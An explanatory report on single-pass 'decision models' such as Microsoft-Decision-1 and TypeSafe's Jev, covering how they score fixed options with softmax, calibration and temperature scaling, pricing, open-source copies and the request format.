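# Microsoft-Decision-1: a model that scores fixed choices instead of writing text

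## How a model can score answers without writing text

Microsoft-Decision-1 is a small AI model that Microsoft released on 9 October 2026 through Microsoft Foundry, its cloud platform for running AI models and building applications on them. The model takes a situation, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. It writes no text, so it can't hold conversations, translate or summarize, as Pogorelec noted in *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026). But much software only needs a choice, such as which team should handle a complaint, whether an email is spam, or whether a command is safe to run. A program can act on a number directly, and a model that produces only numbers can work faster and more cheaply than one that writes sentences. Models of this kind are commonly called decision models, the term Srivastava used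 in the launch post, *Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026).

Much of the demand comes from agents, which are programs in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps, such as calling tools, towards a goal. Each step involves small choices, such as which tool to call, whether the last result is good enough, and whether to stop and ask a person. The next step often has to wait for these choices. Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, repeats Microsoft's calculation that an extra 100 milliseconds on each of 20 consecutive decisions makes the whole task two seconds slower. This small delay adds up over thousands of runs a day.

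### Writing an answer one token at a time

Until recently, developers mostly sent such choices to a large language model (LLM), which produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The network processes the whole prompt in one pass and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually one of the highest-scoring, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

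*Decision Models in Hugging Face* (Gosthipaty and Lysandre, 2026) gives a typical routing problem. A customer complains of being charged twice for a subscription and wants a refund today. The company's software needs to know which team should take the message, how urgent it is and whether the customer is asking for a refund. An LLM can answer these questions, but it has to write the answers out, and the software then has to extract them from the text. Developers usually ask for JSON, a standard format for structured data, and they can force valid JSON by blocking every token that would break the format. But the model still generates the answer one token at a time. *Build your own decision model* (Tahir, 2026) counts 11 passes through the model for one short structured answer, ignoring the tricks engineers use to speed up generation.

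Programs can fail to parse an LLM's answer when nothing constrains the text. Dennis Gubsky, who develops the agent software Loomcycle, had an LLM rank a short list of document passages by relevance. Sometimes the LLM named a passage that was not on the list, added commentary that the program had to strip out, or summarised the passages instead of ranking them. Gubsky wrote in *A model that cannot say the wrong word* (2026) that these failures were rare enough to look like noise but turned up in any long run. When a decision model did the ranking instead, the share of relevant passages that reached the top five rose from 0.588 to 0.740 on LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations.

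Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a page on a site that tests decision models, compares the two approaches on one support ticket about failed payouts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, an LLM, took 1.38 seconds to write a four-line list, with remarks in brackets after some of the answers. Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026, took 0.45 seconds to return scores of 0.97 for the billing team, 0.89 for the customer needing a reply the same day, and 0.66 for "Frustrated" on a four-step mood scale. The comparison covers only one ticket and two unrelated models, so the method of answering may not account for the whole gap. An LLM's speed also depends heavily on how much it writes. An LLM that writes a single letter is nearly as quick as a decision model of the same size, while one that writes out long reasoning before answering is far slower.

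### Scoring the options in one pass

The first pass over the prompt already yields a score for every token the LLM might write next. Single-pass scoring reads the result there and never starts the loop. In the simplest version, which Tahir builds from an ordinary LLM, it works as follows:

1. The program writes the situation, the question and the options into one prompt, with a letter in front of each option, and ends the prompt at the point where the answer would begin.
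2. The network processes the prompt once and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, which engineers call a logit.
3. The program keeps the scores of the option letters and throws the rest away.
4. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

For *n* options with raw scores z₁ to zₙ, softmax gives option *i* the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

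where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

Carmo (2026) runs this on Qwen3-0.6B in *Jev in 25 lines of Python*, a parody post with working code. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its trained parameters. The test email reads: "Payroll asks for your password on a non-company sign-in page."

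| Option | Raw score | Probability after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 26.254 | 0.031 |
| Spam | 27.262 | 0.084 |
| Phishing | 29.614 | 0.885 |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. "Phishing" scores 2.352 higher than "Spam", so it is exp(2.352), or about 10.5, times as probable. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the probabilities.

BranchOne, a decision model that one developer built on a small Qwen model, gets its raw scores differently. It gives each option its own sequence, which contains the situation and the question, followed by the description of that option alone. A small added layer, the scoring head, turns each sequence into a score (Demir, 2026, *BranchOne*). This design removes the letters but needs more computation as the list of options grows.

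The same probabilities can also produce ratings. In an example from Jevals, Jev rated a lukewarm restaurant review on a scale from 0 (negative) to 3 (glowing). It assigned a probability of 0.69 to level 1 and 0.31 to level 2, then returned the weighted average, 1 × 0.69 + 2 × 0.31 = 1.31. A program can use such ratings to sort reviews.

A model that can return only the listed options cannot invent one. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida (2026) makes the stronger claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true only in the narrow sense that the answer will always have the right form. The answer can still be wrong, as Tahir notes about the whole method. The quality of the choice depends on the underlying network. *NOT JEV*, an independent project that runs small models in a web browser, lists results for three of them on the same 102 public test cases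 from TypeSafe. All three use direct scoring, and their agreement with the expected answers ranges from 40.7% for the smallest to 84.5% for the largest, compared with a published 88.3% for Jev.

*NOT JEV* also points out that, because the other scores are thrown away, the probabilities hold only if one of the listed options is right. Suppose an unrestricted LLM would start its answer with A 2% of the time, B 1% and something else 97%. Softmax over A and B alone gives 67% and 33%, and the program gets no sign that neither option fitted. The usual remedy is abstention, which means adding an option such as "cannot tell" for inputs that don't settle the question. Nopanen recommends it for Microsoft's model.

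A decision model can't work through a hard question in writing before it answers, which often helps LLMs, and it doesn't explain its choice. The programmer Simon Willison found this lack of explanation uncomfortable. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026), he wrote that if the model marks a message as spam, the output doesn't show which part of the message led to that result, and that a number alone could hide bias in tasks like ranking job applicants. An LLM will give a reason when asked, though Willison adds that nobody can guarantee the reason is accurate.

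### What a probability of 0.9 should mean

A model's stated probability is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. This match is called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives a 90% probability are right. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, regardless of their stated probabilities. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but predicts the tosses no better than chance.

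Calibration matters in software because other parts of a system act on the model's probabilities. An application may act automatically on answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person for review. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2021) argues that in systems where one model feeds another, engineers can replace a model without adjusting everything downstream if its probabilities keep a stable meaning.

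The Brier score puts a price on bad calibration. For each answer, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), square it, and average over all answers. Lower is better. Take 100 answers, of which 90 are right:

- A model that gives 0.90 every time has a squared gap of 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one. The average is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09.
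- A model that gives 0.99 every time has squared gaps of 0.0001 and 0.9801. The average is (90 × 0.0001 + 10 × 0.9801) / 100, or about 0.098.

The two models are equally accurate. The overconfident one gains a little on each of the 90 right answers and loses more on the 10 wrong ones.

The Brier score also improves when a model separates its safe answers from its doubtful ones. Suppose a third model gives 1.00 to 80 of the answers, all of them right, and 0.50 to the other 20, of which ten are right. Like the model that always gives 0.90, it gets 90 out of 100 and is perfectly calibrated. But its Brier score is better, at 0.05, because it has separated out the 20 answers that a person ought to check. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis subtracts the Brier score from accuracy in its tests of decision models.

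Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated probability, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If a model is right 90% of the time, its error is zero if it always gives a probability of 0.90 and 0.09 if it always gives 0.99.

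### Why raw probabilities run too high

Tahir's home-made decision model shows how large the calibration error can get. It used Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, to answer 1,221 multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA test, and got 59% right. On 809 questions, the model gave its answer a probability above 0.9. Those probabilities averaged nearly 0.99, but only 70% of the answers were right. The expected calibration error was about 0.29. When asked where one would most likely find a bat, the model gave a probability of 0.998 to a cave, over a baseball game, an attic, a zoo and a sporting goods store.

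Neural networks had this problem before chat models existed. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (Oberman, Finlay and colleagues, 2019) reported that the available methods for estimating class probabilities all lacked calibration. But a base LLM, trained only to predict text, is reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). This makes sense because a model minimises its training loss by matching how often each continuation occurs. If A follows a certain kind of text seven times in ten, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

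Post-training is the further training that adapts a base model to a particular job. The same paper finds that post-training a model to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer makes its calibration worse, even when accuracy goes up. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces this result through a line of papers that begins with Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Benchmark scoring seems to be part of the explanation. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and training towards such benchmarks rewards confident guessing. The chat format also contributes, as instruction-trained models are markedly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer coming from the user.

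Asking an LLM to write down its confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem. For instruction-trained models, the stated confidence can be better calibrated than the raw probabilities, but it also tends to be too high, and *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in LLMs, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make it worse. Training aimed at calibration helps. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that an added training stage cut expected calibration error from 22.71 to 10.97, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a model solving problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. An error of 11 points is still large for anyone who wants to act on the number.

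Another repair, temperature scaling, needs no retraining. The developer divides every raw score by one fixed number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between scores, which flattens the probabilities. With T = 2, the phishing email's 0.031, 0.084 and 0.885 become 0.125, 0.206 and 0.669. The order of the options doesn't change, so accuracy doesn't either. The developer uses questions with known answers to find the T that brings stated probability closest to observed frequency.

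Tahir arrived at a temperature of about 3.8, which gives an idea of how overconfident the raw model was. The model still got the same 725 questions right, but its probabilities spread out:

| Probability of the chosen answer | Answers before scaling | Share right | Answers after scaling | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.3 | 3 | 0% | 82 | 23% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 26 | 27% | 217 | 39% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 41 | 27% | 199 | 51% |
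| 0.5–0.6 | 70 | 33% | 166 | 55% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 74 | 36% | 139 | 58% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 77 | 43% | 140 | 77% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 121 | 47% | 169 | 80% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 809 | 70% | 109 | 95% |

The expected calibration error falls from about 0.29 to 0.04. Tahir appears to have fitted the temperature on the same questions used to measure the improvement. This would overstate the improvement, though probably not by much, because the temperature is a single number fitted to over a thousand questions. The bigger worry is that a temperature that suits common-sense quiz questions may be wrong for insurance claims or security alerts. A single number also can't correct a model that is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Gubsky found that the probabilities from several openly available decision models were not comparable from one request to the next, and advises developers to compare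 options only within a single request until they have measured the model on their own data.

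## September 2026: Jev and the rush to build decision models

Software sorted messages and flagged spam long before anyone spoke of decision models. The traditional tool is a trained classifier. Developers label a large set of examples by hand and train a small model to predict the labels. The classifier is very fast and scores each label, but it covers only the labels in its training data. If a company sets up a new support team, someone has to label more messages and train the classifier again.

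Zero-shot classification removed the need for retraining. The developer describes the labels in words with each request, and the model estimates how well each description fits the text. One common method turns every label into a sentence, such as "This message is about billing", and uses a model trained on pairs of sentences to estimate whether the message implies it. For judgements that need more general knowledge, developers turned to LLMs and made them return structured output, which worked but was slow. *What Is Jev, and Can You Run One on Your Own GPU?* (Bartlett, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that takes half a second per decision, and most of that time goes to generating brackets, quotation marks and field names.

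The San Francisco start-up TypeSafe AI launched Jev on 15 September 2026. Jev takes its labels in words, as a zero-shot classifier does, and aims for the general knowledge of an LLM. In *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model*, Copes (2026) calls it a smart `if` statement. Ordinary code can test whether an order is above $100, and with Jev it can also test whether a customer sounds angry.

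### What TypeSafe launched

Diogo Almeida, Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng founded TypeSafe in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile from a developer conference. At OpenAI, Almeida had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains LLMs on people's preferences between replies. That method led to ChatGPT. Gafni had founded a company that applied AI to DNA sequencing, and Sheng had been a research engineer at Meta. They worked out of public view for two years and emerged with $40 million in seed funding.

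In the launch post, Almeida argues that models so good at chat have automated so little because they are unreliable. If a model does a task correctly 95% of the time but gives no sign of when it is wrong, nobody can leave it to do the task alone. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One model", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.

A request to Jev contains a "state", which is the text or data to judge, and one or more questions. At launch there were three types:

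- A Choice question picks one of up to 255 options.
- A Score question places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, each described in words.
- A Noul question returns the probability that a statement is true. The name is short for Bernoulli, as in the probability distribution for yes-or-no events.

Jevals recorded a request about a coding agent that was supposed to fix a failing login test. The agent proposed running a command that overwrites the shared copy of the project's code. Jev's choices were to run the command, ask a person or block it, and it gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking. In the same request, it gave a probability of 0.23 that the task needed the command and 0.91 that the command could overwrite work other people rely on. The answers took 0.42 seconds and cost about two thousandths of a cent. Either asking or blocking stops the agent from going ahead alone, so the near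 tie matters little here.

Jev answers each question in isolation. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation, extra questions therefore barely change the response time and don't make the individual answers worse. But the answers can contradict each other, and the application has to handle any contradictions. The documentation advises developers to ask only for judgements that a knowledgeable person could make in a few seconds, and to split up anything harder. To rate a start-up's pitch, for example, a developer would ask separately about market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then combine the scores with a formula. If priorities change, the developer changes only the formula.

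Jev can't do some tasks even when they are split up. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) notes that, according to TypeSafe, Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. At launch it read only text, up to about 32,000 tokens at a time. Version 1.14 added a question type that returns the position of an object in an image, which TypeSafe considers suitable for prototypes.

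### What is known about the training

TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule rewards or penalises them, and training adjusts the model towards answers that score higher. Almeida's post contrasts RLCD with two established kinds of reinforcement learning, one that rewards replies people prefer and one that rewards outputs a program can verify, such as the solution to a maths problem. RLCD is supposed to reward well-calibrated probabilities.

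The post doesn't give the scoring rule. As Botmonster Tech points out, TypeSafe also published no model card (the usual document on a model's training and limits), no weights and no scores on public benchmarks. It did publish results on its own test cases.

Earlier research shows how such a rule could work. Researchers at MIT developed RLCR, a method in which an LLM gives its confidence along with its answer, and the training penalises misplaced confidence. *RLCR Increases Our Ability to Trust AI*, a post by the venture capital firm Glasswing, explains that ordinary training only marks answers right or wrong, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The MIT researchers found that ordinary training can make calibration worse.

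The squared gap behind the Brier score would serve as a penalty. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* and states a confidence of *q*. Its average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of this with respect to *q* is 2(q − p), so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A model that is right 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it states 0.8, 0.20 if it states 1.0 and 0.25 if it states 0.5. Training with this penalty therefore pushes the model to state probabilities that match how often it is right. Only TypeSafe knows whether RLCD uses this penalty.

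Others were working on the same problem. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a calibration-aware form of reinforcement learning eight months before Jev.

Two outsiders tried to work out what TypeSafe had done. Zhang (2026), in *What Is RLCD?*, suggests that RLCD grew out of reward models, which predict which of two replies a person will prefer. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which applies softmax to the two replies' raw scores. Zhang proposes that TypeSafe extended this from pairs to longer lists with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the probability that an option comes first is its softmax probability over the whole list. The guess fits Almeida's background, since reward models are a central part of learning from human feedback, but Zhang had no inside information.

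In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) inferred Jev's design from its responses to 10,000 requests. In Hume's reconstruction, Jev starts from a pretrained LLM but reads the decision directly from the network's internal representations. Hume also infers that all questions share one reading of the state, and that the options for a question influence one another before the model scores them. This would distinguish Jev from designs such as BranchOne, which scores each option in its own sequence. Requests like Hume's can reveal a good deal about timing and how answers change with the input, but they can't settle how a company trained its model.

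### The claims on speed and cost

Almeida writes in the post that Jev responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds and can be 40 to 200 times faster than LLMs of similar ability on quick judgements. Leading LLMs take 3 to 329 seconds in the comparison. Much of that range must come from differences in how much the models write, and a developer who only wants a label can often limit the length of the output.

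Jevals measured much smaller differences. Jev's median latency was 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, while the medians of six LLMs ran from 0.53 to 2.21 seconds, which makes Jev between 1.1 and 5 times as fast. This doesn't refute TypeSafe's claim, because the six LLMs may not all match Jev's accuracy, but it shows that the speedup depends heavily on which LLM Jev is compared with. Latency also depends on the distance to the server, and Almeida says that TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, where its servers are.

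Goedecke (2026), in *Jev means structured output is interesting again*, is more impressed by Jev's steady response time. Someone got Jev to play the shooter game Doom in real time, which works only if the answers are never late. A program described the state of the game in text and asked Jev questions such as what the current goal should be and whether to hold down the trigger.

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. Almeida puts the input price of existing LLMs at $0.20 to $10, so Jev's is roughly 5 to 240 times lower. But in the Jevals tests, 1,000 decisions cost $0.029 to $0.043 with Jev and $0.023 to $1.50 with the LLMs, so the cheapest LLM could cost less than Jev. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove it isn't subsidising the price.

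AI Engineer's profile summarises TypeSafe's account of the most detailed customer case, the recruitment marketplace Jack & Jill. The company scores 6,000 candidates for each open job and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. Switching the first step from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to Jev cut token costs from about 76 cents to 9 cents per 1,000 candidates. Before the switch, Jack & Jill ran both models on the same candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet, and Gemini's kept 93.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. So Jev did the job equally well for about an eighth of the price, which saves about $4 per job but is far from a hundredfold reduction. This is the kind of use that worried Willison, because Jev gives no reason for ranking one applicant below another.

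### Copies within days

Developers put more than 3,000 projects exploring Jev on the code-sharing site GitHub in five days, according to Botmonster Tech. Many wanted to use the model, but others wanted to replace it, because Jev runs only on TypeSafe's servers and the company restricted access at first. *Kev-9B* (Hermes, 2026), a post on a blog written by an LLM, describes a copy called Kev that appeared four days after the launch. Kev's developer had an automated research loop train it overnight, then published the weights, test results and research log.

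An engineer at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, began to track these efforts. 박정환 (2026), in *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리*, a Korean overview from 5 October, goes through the tracker's 66 entries. Eleven are explanations, benchmarks or claims that the method already existed. The other 55 follow three recipes:

| Recipe | Projects | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 18 | Reads the scores of the options from an existing LLM, without new training | openjev |
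| Training | 33 | Adds a scoring layer or a small set of new weights to an existing model and trains it on decisions | Kev |
| Diffusion | 4 | Uses a model that fills in many positions of a text at once | LocalJev |

The decoding recipe is the easiest. The program processes the state once, keeps the intermediate results in memory and scores all the options against them in one batch. This reproduces Jev's input, output and speed with any suitable open-weight model, even on a home computer. Bartlett ran a version on a single graphics card. The recipe doesn't reproduce Jev's training, so the probabilities are only as well calibrated as the underlying LLM's, and those of chat models are usually too high.

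The trained copies come closer, mostly by building on Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma models. None of them implements RLCD, because nobody outside TypeSafe knows what it is. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, used the diffusion recipe to build LocalJev. Microsoft owns GitHub, so part of Microsoft had experimented with a Jev-like model before the company released its own.

These projects show that Jev's format and speed were easy to copy. Open models also came close on accuracy. In early October, none had overtaken Jev on the tracker's index, but a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model with no additional training was within 0.6 points of it. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's size, so it is unknown whether Jev gets the same accuracy from a smaller and cheaper network.

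### A new class of model or an old technique

TypeSafe describes Jev as the first of a new class of models, but a post on X that Hume quotes mocked the launch as "12 million views for a JSON classifier". Carmo made the same point with the 25-line script.

The sceptics are right that the scoring isn't new. Softmax over a fixed set of options is standard, and Jevals agrees that Jev's method is close to zero-shot classification. The Hugging Face tracker includes two entries because of their claims to have done this first. One is GLiNER 2.5, a family of small models from Fastino. Goedecke likes Jev but also finds it not very different from an LLM with structured output, and thinks the interface is the interesting part.

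Hume thinks this misses the point. Companies build fraud checks and content moderation on the confidence levels that ordinary LLMs write down, even though these are unreliable. If TypeSafe has trained a general model whose probabilities stay accurate on questions it has never seen, that model would be more valuable than the scoring trick, and Carmo's script would not replace it.

The case for a new class of model therefore rests on calibration. Customers can check it on their own data without the weights or a paper, and TypeSafe recommends doing so before setting thresholds. But a good result at one company is weak evidence of how the model will do at another. Showing that RLCD works in general would take tests on many kinds of data, which the launch didn't provide. The launch offered an old technique in a much more convenient form and at a low price, along with a promising but unproven training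 method.

### Larger rivals and an $870 million round

Larger companies soon offered decision models too. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects websites, released one called Clef on 1 October. It published the weights, so customers can run Clef on their own machines, which they can't do with Jev. OpenAI introduced a Decisions API, and Amazon's cloud business AWS released Strands Decider. The AI search company Perplexity has a model called Decider, and Liquid AI has one called d1.

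Investors still wanted to fund TypeSafe despite the competition. The Information's *Jev Fervor Leads to Talk of Big Valuation Boost* reported early talks about a round of $1 billion or more. On 9 October, the day Microsoft released Microsoft-Decision-1, TypeSafe announced in a jokey post, *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026), that it had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and its partner Martin Casado joined TypeSafe's board. Sequoia Capital and the earlier investor DCVC also took part.

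潘's *a16z领投，AI决策模型Jev爆火数周即完成8.7亿融资，估值75亿美元*, a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg and TechCrunch, quotes Casado as saying that the industry already had a Jev-shaped hole. Developers told him that they had always wanted to do what Jev does and had been doing it badly. This can justify investing even if the technique isn't new, as long as TypeSafe stays ahead of everyone else who has noticed the gap.

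The adoption figures are hard to interpret. TypeSafe's post says that a third of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, "are getting their Jev on". That would be about 167 companies. Deutscher (2026), in *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*, reported that these companies had adopted the model, but TypeSafe's wording could also include companies where a single engineer tried it. TypeSafe declined to name the customers. 潘's report adds that Jev passed a million users within days, but that figure doesn't show how many of them stayed or paid.

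TypeSafe, which has just over 20 employees, told reporters that Jev processes trillions of tokens a day and that the company makes an operating profit. It gave no revenue figure, but at the list price of $42,000 per trillion input tokens, each trillion processed daily would bring in about $15 million a year. At five trillion a day, revenue would be about $77 million a year, and the company's valuation would be nearly a hundred times that.

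## 9 October 2026: what Microsoft released

Microsoft announced its model on the day of TypeSafe's funding round. Achint Srivastava, a vice president of software engineering in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote the launch post on Command Line, a Microsoft publication for developers. He proposes using the model for routing, classification, prioritization, verification and workflow control. These are jobs inside other software, so most people affected by the model's answers won't know it was involved. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also presented the model in a post.

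Microsoft acquired Srivastava's earlier start-up, Pi Labs, which built tools for evaluating AI systems. Microsoft-Decision-1 can also grade AI systems, but no published source shows that Pi Labs' technology went into it. Microsoft built the model by post-training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The company's AI Superintelligence team trains its own MAI models from scratch. Microsoft's Foundry catalog labels those models "Microsoft AI" and lists Microsoft-Decision-1 without that label.

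### General release or preview

Foundry customers could deploy the model on the day of the announcement. Srivastava promised in the post to bring it "soon" to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and it was available there by 11 October. Microsoft didn't publish the weights, so customers can't run the model on their own machines as they can with Cloudflare's Clef.

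On 17 November, Microsoft added a way to use Microsoft-Decision-1 without deploying it. Microsoft's *Announcing Decision APIs as actions in Azure Logic Apps* (2026) introduced three ready-made steps, Yes/No, Choice and Score, for Logic Apps, its service for automating workflows. Microsoft manages the model behind these steps, which launched in public preview.

Sources disagree on whether the model itself was generally available or still in preview in October. Nopanen, who deployed it within days of the launch, found it marked "Generally Available, version 1" in Foundry, and Pogorelec also reported a general release. But on 24 October the catalog listed the model as "Preview". In November, Kim and Qardahji (2026) wrote on Microsoft's own blog, in *Microsoft-Decision-1 as a judge in Foundry Evaluations*, that it had been in public preview since 9 October. Either Microsoft changed the status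 after the launch or the first label was a mistake.

The label matters because Microsoft, in a guide to its voice agents, says it doesn't recommend preview features for production workloads, meaning software that real customers depend on. A company that follows this advice couldn't be sure the model was ready for such use until 18 November, when Microsoft released version 1.1 as generally available.

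### An interface borrowed from Jev

Microsoft's request format has the same fields as Jev's, although Microsoft describes it only as similar to the "system-one API". PyTorchKR's *Microsoft, Jev 호환 API의 결정 모델 Microsoft-Decision-1 출시* (2026), an overview on a Korean forum for AI developers, compares the two companies' documentation. Both services have addresses that end in `/v1/systemone`, and Microsoft kept TypeSafe's odd word "noul" for a yes/no question.

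A request has three parts:

- `state` holds the material to judge, as plain text or as JSON.
- `model` holds the name that the developer gave the model when deploying it in Foundry.
- `questions` holds one or more named questions, each with a type, instructions and criteria.

The developer can choose among three types of question:

| Type | What it asks | What the model returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
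| `noul` | Is this true? | A probability from 0 to 1 | Does this reply promise the customer a refund? |
| `choice` | Which option is it? | The selected option and a probability for every option | Which team should handle this ticket? |
| `score` | How much? | A position on an ordered scale and a probability for every level | How severe is this incident? |

Srivastava also lists rubric-based grading, in which the model judges an AI system's response or an agent's action against written criteria. This has no question type of its own, but according to PyTorchKR, Microsoft's documentation lists grading AI output as a use for `score`.

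The model accepts up to 32,768 tokens (very roughly 25,000 English words), about as many as Jev did at launch. Because the state can be JSON, an application can send a customer's record without first turning it into prose. The model always returns its answer as JSON.

In theory, a developer can take a request written for Jev, change the address, login details and model name, and send it to Microsoft. Microsoft charges the same price as Jev, $0.042 per million input tokens. A company can therefore easily run the two models side by side on its own data, or switch from one supplier to the other. PyTorchKR found that Jev's responses include a `confidence` field that Microsoft's documentation doesn't mention, so a program that relies on this field might need changes.

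### One ticket, three questions

Microsoft's documentation describes a support ticket that an application needs to route to a team, rate for severity and check for repeat contact, all in one request. The example below follows the same pattern with an invented ticket and rates urgency instead of severity. It begins with the question about the team:

```json
{
  "model": "ticket-triage",
  "state": "The invoices page has shown an error since yesterday. I already wrote to you about it. We have to bill our customers by 5 p.m. today.",
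  "questions": {
    "team": {
      "type": "choice",
      "instructions": "Who should deal with this message?",
      "criteria": {
        "billing": "Money the customer owes us or wants back",
        "engineering": "Something in the product is broken",
        "support": "The customer needs help using the product"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The developer then adds two more entries under `questions`. The first, `urgency`, is a `score` question with four levels, numbered 0 to 3: can wait, this week, today, immediately. The second, `repeat_contact`, is a `noul` question about whether the customer has written about this problem before. A response could contain the following answers, with numbers invented for illustration.

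| Question | Answer | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| `team` | engineering | billing 0.11, engineering 0.86, support 0.03 |
| `urgency` | 2.17 | can wait 0.01, this week 0.06, today 0.68, immediately 0.25 |
| `repeat_contact` | 0.97 | (the answer is itself the probability) |

The service returns the answers in a JSON object called `answers`, keyed by question name, along with the name of the deployed model and the number of tokens used.

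The ticket mentions invoices and billing, so a simple keyword filter would probably send it to the billing team. But under the criteria, billing handles money between the company and this customer, and engineering handles broken pages.

The urgency score is a weighted average, as with Jev: 0 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.06 + 2 × 0.68 + 3 × 0.25 = 2.17. Microsoft recommends using such scores to rank items or to compare them with a threshold, and advises against reading them as absolute grades. The average can also hide how widely the probability is spread across levels. A ticket with a probability of 0.5 each for "this week" and "today" scores 1.5, as does one with 0.5 each for "can wait" and "immediately". A person should look at the second ticket soon, but the application can tell the two apart only by reading the individual probabilities.

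The model can answer the question about repeat contact only from what the application puts into the state. This customer mentions an earlier message. If the customer hadn't, the application would have needed to include their previous tickets in the request, because the model cannot look them up.

If the whole message is "It still doesn't work", the developer can add "cannot tell" as a fourth option. This option needs testing like the others, because the model may still pick a team when it should abstain. A `noul` question can't include such an option because it returns a single number, and 0.5 could mean either that the evidence is mixed or that there is none. A developer who needs to know the difference can ask a `choice` question with the options "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

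### What the model is not for

Microsoft-Decision-1 gives no reasons and can't answer open-ended questions. A Microsoft sales demo, *Implementing Next Best Action (NBA) in Foundry with Microsoft-Decision-1* (2026), illustrates where these limits begin to matter. Its application helps a sales representative decide which of several fictional customers to approach. It uses the model to select a fitting action for each customer and to rate the customer's priority.

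In the first scenario, Microsoft-Decision-1, OpenAI's older LLM GPT-4o and a fixed scoring formula all agreed on the ranking. The formula was the simplest adequate solution there and used no tokens. In the second scenario, two customers had asked for a meeting. Apex promised a larger deal but had no approved budget, while Summit had funding for a smaller pilot project. The formula treated the two meeting requests as equal and put Apex first. Both models put Summit first, which was the answer the demo's author intended. This shows that the models used context that the formula lacked, though an invented case with an intended answer is weak evidence about real sales.

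The representative next asked whether the company could propose a rollout that fits the customer's deadline and budget. A person or an LLM has to work out and write that proposal, because picking an item from a list doesn't answer the question.

The demo also leaves some decisions to ordinary code instead of the models. A third customer, Coastal, had asked the company not to make contact until 23 October. The code enforces this request before the application accepts any recommendation, so a large potential deal can't outweigh it. This is a sensible precaution with any model that returns probabilities, because even a very small chance of breaking a firm rule adds up over thousands of decisions.

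The original model also lacks image input and reads only text. Microsoft added image input in version 1.1. Foundry customers who needed it sooner could use OpenAI's Decisions API, which accepts both images and text, from 22 October. Microsoft was therefore selling a direct competitor to its own model on the same platform within two weeks of the launch.

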